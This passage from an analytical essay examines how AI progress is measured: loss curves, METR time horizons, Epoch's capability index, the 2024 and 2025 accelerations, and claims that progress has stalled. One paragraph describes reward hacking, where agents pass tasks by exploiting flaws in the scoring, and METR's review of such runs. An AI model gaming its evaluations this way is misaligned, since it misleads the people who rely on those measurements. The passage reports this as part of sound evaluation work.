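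| The training data contain more code | Below the earlier curve | Losses on other kinds of text |
| The tokenizer changed | Shifted up or down at the change | Loss per character |

A chart of loss against compute would best show whether compute alone was enough, which is the question for premise 1. It would also show whether OpenAI made progress in the years when loss stayed flat. OpenAI may have spent those years reaching GPT-4's loss with less and less compute, to make its models cheaper. The newer models would then lie to the left of GPT-4 at the same height, while a chart of loss against date would not show this progress.

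Without the chart, we can't estimate even roughly how much compute the fall took, because the answer depends on the unknown floor. If the corrected Chinchilla exponent applied to OpenAI's code, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would take about 11 times as much compute with a floor of 0.5, about 34 times with a floor of 0.6, and about 870 times with a floor of 0.7. xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. An increase of that size could explain the whole fall if the floor is below about 0.58. If the floor is 0.7, better methods or data must have caused much of the fall.

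### Ivanov's regression

Ivanov asked how quickly models improve when their pretraining loss doesn't. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version on text written after all of the models' training data, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

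ECI = a − b·L + c·t

Here L is the loss, t is the release date in years, and a, b and c are constants. Ivanov estimates that c, the yearly gain for models with equal loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Gains at a fixed loss were therefore 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

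The formula explains 90% of the variation in the scores, but the models differ enormously in size, and much of the variation is probably the difference between small and large ones. This fit is little evidence of how well 19 models spread over 18 months can separate the effect of time from the effect of loss, which is hard to do if newer models also tend to have lower losses. Ivanov reports that some changes to the method, such as using only one company's models, can move the estimate more strongly, but 52% stayed within the error range of every variant.

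Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI's figures suggest that the rate can sometimes be much higher. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the AECI rose by 22 points at almost the same loss, or about 24 points a year. That period includes the first use of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Every model in Ivanov's sample came after that step, so the regression measures only later improvements.

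The 52% includes anything that raises scores without lowering the loss, so it isn't the share of progress due to reinforcement learning either. Longer reasoning counts towards it, as do practice on material that resembles the tests and later training on better examples or on the answers of stronger closed models.

### Consequences for the two arguments

The chain from compute to loss to capability can't explain OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, because loss barely changed while capability scores rose by an amount that would normally take years. Predicting steady growth from scaling laws therefore requires replacing K(L), capability as a function of loss, with something like K(L, t), in which capability also grows over time for other reasons. In Ivanov's sample, those other reasons account for about half of the pace of growth, and no pretraining law predicts how long they will last.

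When Marcus wrote in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed, OpenAI's mainstream models had been close to GPT-4's loss for almost two years, so people who saw a plateau in pretraining were partly right about OpenAI. But a larger model, GPT-4.5, reached a lower loss that same month, so the plateau doesn't show that the scaling law had broken. Capability hadn't stalled either, since o1 had already gained 15 points over GPT-4o without any change in loss.

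## How the scale of measurement shapes the curve

On the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o1 scored about 15 points more than GPT-4o. That gap shows that o1 was better, but not whether it was slightly better or several times as good. That matters for the claim that AI improves exponentially, which requires a scale on which multiplying capability means something (premise 4). The choice of scale also affects the shape of the trend. On ordinary axes, METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards, while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line.

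### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Race positions show that the second-place runner beat the third-place runner, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task.

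Celsius has no true zero, so ratios of Celsius temperatures mean nothing. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 °C double at each step, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104, which rise by 36% and then 53%.

An ordinal scale is enough to say that a new model is better than an old one. Saying that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, because one has to compare the sizes of gains at different dates. Exponential growth means multiplication by a constant factor, so it requires a ratio scale.

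The table shows five invented models, released a year apart, on three scales.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Task length at 50% success | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

The index grows linearly, by ten points a year, while the task length grows exponentially, doubling every year. The success rate gains 13 percentage points, then 17, 17 and 13, so it seems to be slowing down by the end. Yet the models are the same in all three rows and rank in the same order, and each row can be calculated from either of the others. For example, the task length in minutes is 15 × 2^((index − 100)/10).

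### Does general capability have a natural scale?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that capability has no natural scale. A test score is connected to capability by two links, one from the score to the skill being tested and one from that skill to whatever people care about. If both links are imprecise, the model with the higher score is probably still more capable, but the gap in scores doesn't show how much more capable it is. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Even a perfect measurement of a skill may not solve this problem. Running speed has a ratio scale, but a footballer who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

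Lewis applies the same argument to the time horizon. METR's estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the gain between these two versions would exceed all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds that implausible and suggests that the exponential comes from measuring tasks by how long people take to complete them. As a problem gets harder for someone, the time they need grows exponentially. A child may work out a multiplication in a minute, but would need years of study before solving a problem from a doctoral exam. A steady gain in ability would then produce an exponentially growing time horizon.

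The best reply is that some scales have a meaning outside AI research. People buy labour by the hour and pay for it in money, and both hours and money have a true zero. A manager who can delegate an eight-hour job instead of a four-hour job has delegated twice as much work, whether or not the model is twice as intelligent. The comparison between the two versions of Opus would look the same for any repeated doubling, because each new term in the series 1, 2, 4, 8 exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones. It seems absurd only if hours are supposed to measure capability in general.

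Lewis accepts part of this reply and considers economic measures the least bad option, but warns that the time horizon is only loosely connected to economic value. While the horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown with AI to a 20% speedup.

Premise 4 can therefore be true of a particular quantity, such as the length of software tasks or the price of a result, without being true of capability in general. Measurements can support or refute the claim that AI capability grows exponentially only once someone specifies a quantity, such as the time horizon.

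### How METR measures the time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of its tasks. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

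An AI agent, which is a model equipped with tools such as a program for running code, then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The invented models in the table above follow this curve with b = 1. Model E has a 50% horizon of four hours, so its success rate on one-hour tasks is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%, which makes its 80% horizon one hour. A larger b would bring the two horizons closer together.

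A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate averages 50%, but its rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends on whose completion times METR uses. The people it hires don't know the project, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to an expert colleague's. Lewis notes that on tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired.

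Many errors of this kind don't affect the growth rate. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28–47%, because times from successful attempts leave out people who would have needed longer.

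METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. Growth from one minute to 16 hours is 9.9 doublings. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the shortest, the true growth would be 10.9 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 9% shorter.

### How fast the time horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. The table compares the doubling times, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

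| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the 196-day figure for the new version is based on both new results and the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

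Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the falling doubling times suggest that the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, or that it switched from one exponential to a steeper one. The estimate for the period since 2024 is the least certain because it uses the fewest models. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

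The choice of tasks also matters. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for new ones made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

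Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time it takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

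If a model series improved steadily, its horizon should then have grown quickly over the easy stretch and more slowly afterwards. METR's estimates show the opposite. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 60 minutes, doubling about every 5.6 months. By Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had reached 320 minutes, doubling about every 3.7 months. These rough calculations use only three models, whose estimates have wide error ranges, but they suggest that correcting for Fithian's finding would make the recent acceleration look stronger.

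### How Epoch AI builds its index

A single benchmark can't follow AI progress for long. As Ho and colleagues explain, it gives 0% to a bad model and to a terrible one, and 100% to any model that is good enough. It separates models only in the middle of its range, and they pass through that range quickly. The ECI joins many benchmarks together with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

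The scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Each prediction stays the same if we add 100 to every C and every D, or if we double every C and D and halve every α. Epoch AI therefore sets the zero and the unit by choosing two anchor points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis points out that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

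The anchors also largely determine the headline speed. The two models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, less than 14 months apart, so the 20 points between them amount to nearly 18 points a year by definition. If Epoch AI had set the models 2 points apart, the same progress would be 1.8 points a year. Only comparisons between different stretches of the index can be informative, and only if it is an interval scale.

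Lewis doubts that equal steps in ECI score represent equal gains in capability. The formula assumes that going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well, and they would space the models differently. When Lewis replaced every ECI score with the model's rank, the ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the scores, and the chart looked much the same. Ranks don't show the size of a gain, and they rise faster when companies release many small upgrades instead of one big one. A nearly straight line on this chart is therefore weak evidence that capability grows linearly.

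The index also relies on little data. By Lewis's count, it uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. By comparison, a human intelligence test may have hundreds of questions, each tried out on thousands of people.

### Is a straight ECI line exponential growth in something else?

It is, in at least three other quantities. One is the odds of success, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate. Rearranging the ECI formula gives

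score / (1 − score) = e^(α(C − D))

If C rises by the same amount every year, the odds grow by a constant factor. If that factor is e (about 2.7) on some benchmark, a model series could score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years, while its odds rose from 0.37 to 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. The factor differs between benchmarks because α does, so each benchmark has its own exponential and there isn't a single one for capability as a whole.

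The time horizon is another such quantity. METR's formula has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the human time in place of D. METR in effect estimates a position on a scale like the ECI and publishes its exponential, in hours. Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of METR's tasks. The logarithm of the horizon also tracks the ECI fairly well. The straight line and the steep curve therefore largely show the same progress on different scales.

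Ho and colleagues' ECI score rises with the logarithm of training compute, so when the score rises in a straight line over time, compute is also growing exponentially.

The straight line isn't evidence against exponential growth, and the time horizon isn't independent evidence for it. A bend in either line would be more informative, unless the scale changed at the same point.

### The break of 2024

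The best ECI score began rising faster in 2024. In one Epoch AI analysis, the yearly gain rose from 6 points to 14, and in another it rose from 8 to 15. Epoch AI's later estimate of the current rate is 16.6 points a year.

These figures are compatible, since both support a rough doubling: the increase is 2.3-fold in one analysis and 1.9-fold in the other. The fit depends on how far back the data go and where the break falls. The scores of old models can also shift when new results enter the index, because the program estimates everything together. The 16.6-point figure covers only the steep part of the line and includes newer models. The difference between 15 and 16.6 is too small to count as a further acceleration.

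Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speedup in several measures and links it to the arrival of reasoning models that year. These measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Lewis offers a rival explanation, that the tests changed rather than the pace of progress. Benchmark makers responded to reasoning models with new tests of mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. The benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so the same improvement produces a larger rise in score. In principle the α in the formula corrects for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which real benchmarks do only approximately.

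METR's tasks could have a similar flaw. The shortest are single actions, while the longer ones need many steps to go right, so a small gain per step makes a large difference over the whole task. Steady progress would then seem to speed up as models moved from short tasks to long ones. If so, the breaks in the ECI and the time horizon don't confirm each other, because both measures have the same distortion.

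WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation well. But the artefact can't be the full explanation, because o1 far outscored GPT-4o on the same AIME problems with the same scoring. Reasoning models were a large advance in mathematics, though Lewis's objection makes it much less certain that progress doubled in all areas.

### Too few hard tasks

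By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals about 16 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every 131 days.

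In January, Cotra's median prediction for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of it staying below about 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, even though the exact figure for Opus 4.6 was unreliable.

At this level, the curve fit can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks, and when Lewis counted those failures as successes, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%. This happened because a single curve has to fit both short and long tasks. With every short task solved, the best fit is a steeper curve, which drops to 50% success at a shorter task length.

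An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and people then review the suspicious ones. Their decisions can change the measured horizon substantially. If all the tasks take humans 16 hours and an agent passes half of its runs, its horizon is 16 hours. If reviewers find that a tenth of all the runs were illegitimate passes and count them as failures, the success rate drops to 40% and the horizon to 10.7 hours (with b = 1).

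METR does not have estimates for some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, according to a page it last updated in May 2026. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A gap at the end of the chart is therefore not evidence of a plateau. A cluster of points around 16 hours is not evidence of one either, because METR considers its measurements above that level unreliable.

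On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on abilities that matter for AI research, which it warns are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

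Longer tasks can extend METR's existing scale, but they don't settle how to measure judgement. A person can spend a day or a month designing a test, and the time spent doesn't show whether the test is any good. The doubling time describes well-specified tasks, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter time horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

### Anthropic's speedup since late 2025

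A second break appears in Anthropic's results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the estimate, described earlier, that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. The public evidence for it comes mainly from the AECI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year.

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR unusual access, providing test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and time with researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. It dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts internal and public models on one timeline. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

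Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the Mythos models and no change in the rate of progress. When the unreleased internal models are included, that explanation no longer works, and the estimated speedup is about 1.9-fold. dprkay found that a combination, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump from a larger model happens once, while a steeper slope keeps adding points.

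Sources also differ on the comparison period. Mowshowitz gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the latest year with the 12 months before it. The choice probably matters little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, scored 130 and 140, a gain of about 15 points a year, roughly half of 29.

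The claim that progress became "twice as fast" also depends on premise 4, but only on the weaker requirement of an interval scale. If a point near the top of the AECI represents half as much improvement as a point lower down, progress didn't speed up. No one can rule this out from the index alone, and the supporting evidence that METR considered most informative isn't public.

Anthropic's pace can double without much effect on the industry's best score. The table shows the scores of two invented companies at the start of each year.

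| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 112 | 120 | 136 | 152 | 168 |
| Company B | 98 | 112 | 126 | 140 | 169 |
| Best score | 112 | 120 | 136 | 152 | 169 |

Company A speeds up at the start of 2024 and Company B at the start of 2026. The best score starts to rise faster in 2024 but barely changes pace in 2026, because Company B is still catching up. This could explain why the ECI frontier stayed on its earlier trend while METR found a doubling at Anthropic. If Company B keeps up its new pace after taking the lead, the best score will speed up again.

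nostalgebraist uses a similar breakdown to argue, as described earlier, that Anthropic's speedup is the boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024, arriving late. That boost had put OpenAI so far ahead that its own trend became the industry's.

This reading is simpler than METR's, but two facts count against it. Anthropic had a reasoning model in February 2025, well before the break, so the reading works only if its large-scale reinforcement learning came much later. Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year was also close to the industry's pace after the 2024 break. If the AECI and the ECI have similar units, a delayed version of OpenAI's change would have to raise Anthropic's pace to nearly twice the pace OpenAI reached.

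METR's explanation also requires algorithms to improve much faster, because training compute is not growing faster and so can't contribute to the speedup. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, doubling the overall growth rate requires efficiency to grow 2.7 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three. If researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so the labour input has to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that labour input must grow roughly tenfold, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold, which is consistent with Cotra's figure, although people can easily misjudge how much faster a tool makes them.

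METR saw Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and on how the company divided its training compute, the best data for testing nostalgebraist's explanation, and still attributed most of the speedup to AI. That is a good reason to favour METR's reading, but outsiders can't check it while the figures remain secret. Future scores could help distinguish the two explanations. After a one-time boost from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's trend should stay straight at its new slope or flatten, while a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next could keep making it steeper.

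## Whether progress has stalled

Some people say AI progress has stalled, while METR and its critics argue about whether its pace has doubled. "Stalled" can mean four different things, and each needs separate evidence.

| Meaning of "stalled" | What would show it | What people often cite instead |
|---|---|---|
| Loss has stopped falling | Several larger models with no lower loss on the same text | A curve that looks level on ordinary axes |
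| Loss is falling less than the scaling law predicts | A loss above the curve extrapolated from smaller models trained the same way | A new model that disappoints its users |
| Benchmark gains are shrinking | Smaller yearly gains on several tests that still have plenty of room, at similar spending | A score near 100% that has stopped rising |
| AI has stopped becoming more useful at work | The same success rate, year after year, on the same mix of real tasks | Low profits, or no visible effect on GDP |

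Progress can stall by one measure while continuing by others. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their capability scores kept rising. A model can also have a higher loss than predicted and still predict text better than any earlier model. Benchmark scores can rise for years without the models helping people much at work, if the tests leave out what makes the work hard.

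### Orion and the reports of November 2024

In November 2024, employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their companies' next models were falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news summary, collects their accounts. OpenAI's new model, known internally as Orion, had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's staff said the next Gemini's results were disappointing despite more data and compute, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

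The employees were anonymous, and the summary gives no losses or compute figures for the new models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Amodei were selling the models in question, so their public replies were not much better as evidence. Altman said "There is no wall", and Amodei said that Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off but that it could happen at any time. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found another laboratory, said the age of scaling had given way to a new age of discovery.

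The Orion story is less surprising than it sounded. If Orion matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, the whole run used about four times the compute needed to match GPT-4. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, four times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 22%, while 70 times lowers it by 53%. The scaling law therefore predicted a much smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

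Orion may have missed even that smaller target. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and the losses that Pachocki later published fall from 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.88 for GPT-4.5. That drop would be 22% of GPT-4's reducible loss only if the reducible loss were about 0.15, which would put the floor at about 0.76. But a later OpenAI model has already reached 0.76, and Pachocki expects 0.7, so the floor must be lower, and a 22% reduction would have taken GPT-4.5's loss below 0.88.

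This calculation applies an exponent measured on web text to computer code, and it relies on an anonymous remark about a quarter of a training run. Still, it is some evidence that the loss of one company's model fell less than the scaling law predicts. It fits gw's suggestion that OpenAI had trouble training larger models. The loss of OpenAI's models has fallen rapidly since early 2026, which makes a permanent limit unlikely.

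The three companies responded by putting more effort into later training and longer reasoning, and benchmark gains grew. Epoch AI found an acceleration, which it links to reasoning models, in three of the four measures it tested. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. Several other accelerating curves fitted the data almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain, but gains were clearly not shrinking.

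A delay at one company is weak evidence about the whole field. In 2026, Google went more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash series. Then Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a combined index of many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That was 23 points higher than Google's previous large model and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

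GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had a lukewarm reception. It scored well above GPT-4o but below o1, which was already available. These results were good evidence that larger pretraining runs were no longer the quickest way to raise scores, but not that they had stopped working.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Its name encouraged people to expect another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and many were disappointed. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-5 used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, about a fifth as much as Grok 4 and only about five times as much as GPT-4. Earlier generations had each used roughly 70 times as much as the one before, so GPT-5 was not a test of another full step in scale.

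The disappointment with GPT-5 had some basis in its scores. It scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, three points more than o3 had scored four months earlier. At the trend of 16.6 points a year, the gain would have been about five points. But a two-point shortfall over four months is too small to establish a slowdown.

That month, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the long-run trend, at least on software tasks, but without the very large jump he had thought possible. Some readers took GPT-5 as support for the thesis that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who proposed the thesis, warned in a heading of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards the thesis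 may not have understood it. The thesis is mainly about how quickly people and companies adopt AI, so one weak model would not confirm it.

Greenblatt's assessment was reasonable in August 2025, but it was soon out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes. By April 2026, the leading estimate was roughly 17 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, but that explains only a little of the increase.

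### The Stanford panel of November 2026

The AI100 report is the most recent of the well-known stall reports and has the most distinguished authors. Stanford University convenes a panel every five years to assess the state of AI. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of 12 experts. The panel members credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but they now expect shortages of good data and the cost of compute to limit scaling.

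This is an argument about inputs (premise 2), so the panel's worry could be justified even if none of the four kinds of stall has begun. Twelve days after the panel published its report on 10 November, OpenAI published figures in which its loss was falling much faster than before. The panel had allowed for such developments, warning that "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

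The panel's economic finding has held up better. The experts write that AI "is not yet paying its way", since its effect doesn't appear in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. But AI can keep becoming more useful while investment in it earns a poor return, because revenue can grow very fast and still be far below costs. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, while the industry's spending on chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year.

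### Forecasts that expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares numerical predictions of AI progress with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. According to Todd, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

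The table gives some of the forecasts. FrontierMath is the set of very hard mathematics problems mentioned earlier, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
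| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. He had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came close to that score more than three years early.

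Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw such progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

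Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains on a test as equal progress. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so very low scores can be closer to a rapid rise than they seem.

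This record is strong evidence against a general stall in benchmark gains, and revenue suggests that customers also found the models more useful. It is much weaker evidence for exponential growth, because forecasters would also have missed by a wide margin if progress had been linear but twice as fast as they expected. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and the biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment.

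### What a nearly perfect score can show

Several tests have gone from hard to nearly solved within two years. In February 2025, OpenAI's research agent scored 26% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*). In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table adds FrontierMath and shows how much the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose on each test.

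| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in points | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26% (February 2025) | 74% (November 2026) | 48 | 8-fold |
| FrontierMath | 40% (end of 2025) | 94% (September 2026) | 54 | 24-fold |

If the odds on FrontierMath rise another 24-fold over the next nine months, the score will go from 94% to 99.7%, a gain of less than six points after a gain of 54. On a chart of the scores, progress would seem to have almost stopped, although the odds would be rising as fast as before. The score would stay at 94% if progress really had stopped, but it could also stay there because a few questions in the test are faulty. Scores this close to the maximum therefore can't be used to tell a stall from rapid progress.

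The rise to 94% doesn't show exponential growth either, because a line, an exponential and many other curves can pass through two measurements of the odds. Even a full series would only describe the odds on this one set of problems.

Tests can become much worse at distinguishing between models well before scores approach 100%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder version of a test that grades whether AI-written code is good enough for a project to accept. The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading. The table compares six models on both versions.

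| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On the old version, fewer than eight points separate the best model from the worst. On the new one, the difference is almost 22 points, and SWE-2 drops from third place to last. Someone who saw only the old scores might conclude that the leading companies had all reached the same limit. The models are the same in both versions, so the lower scores on the new one aren't a decline.

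### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

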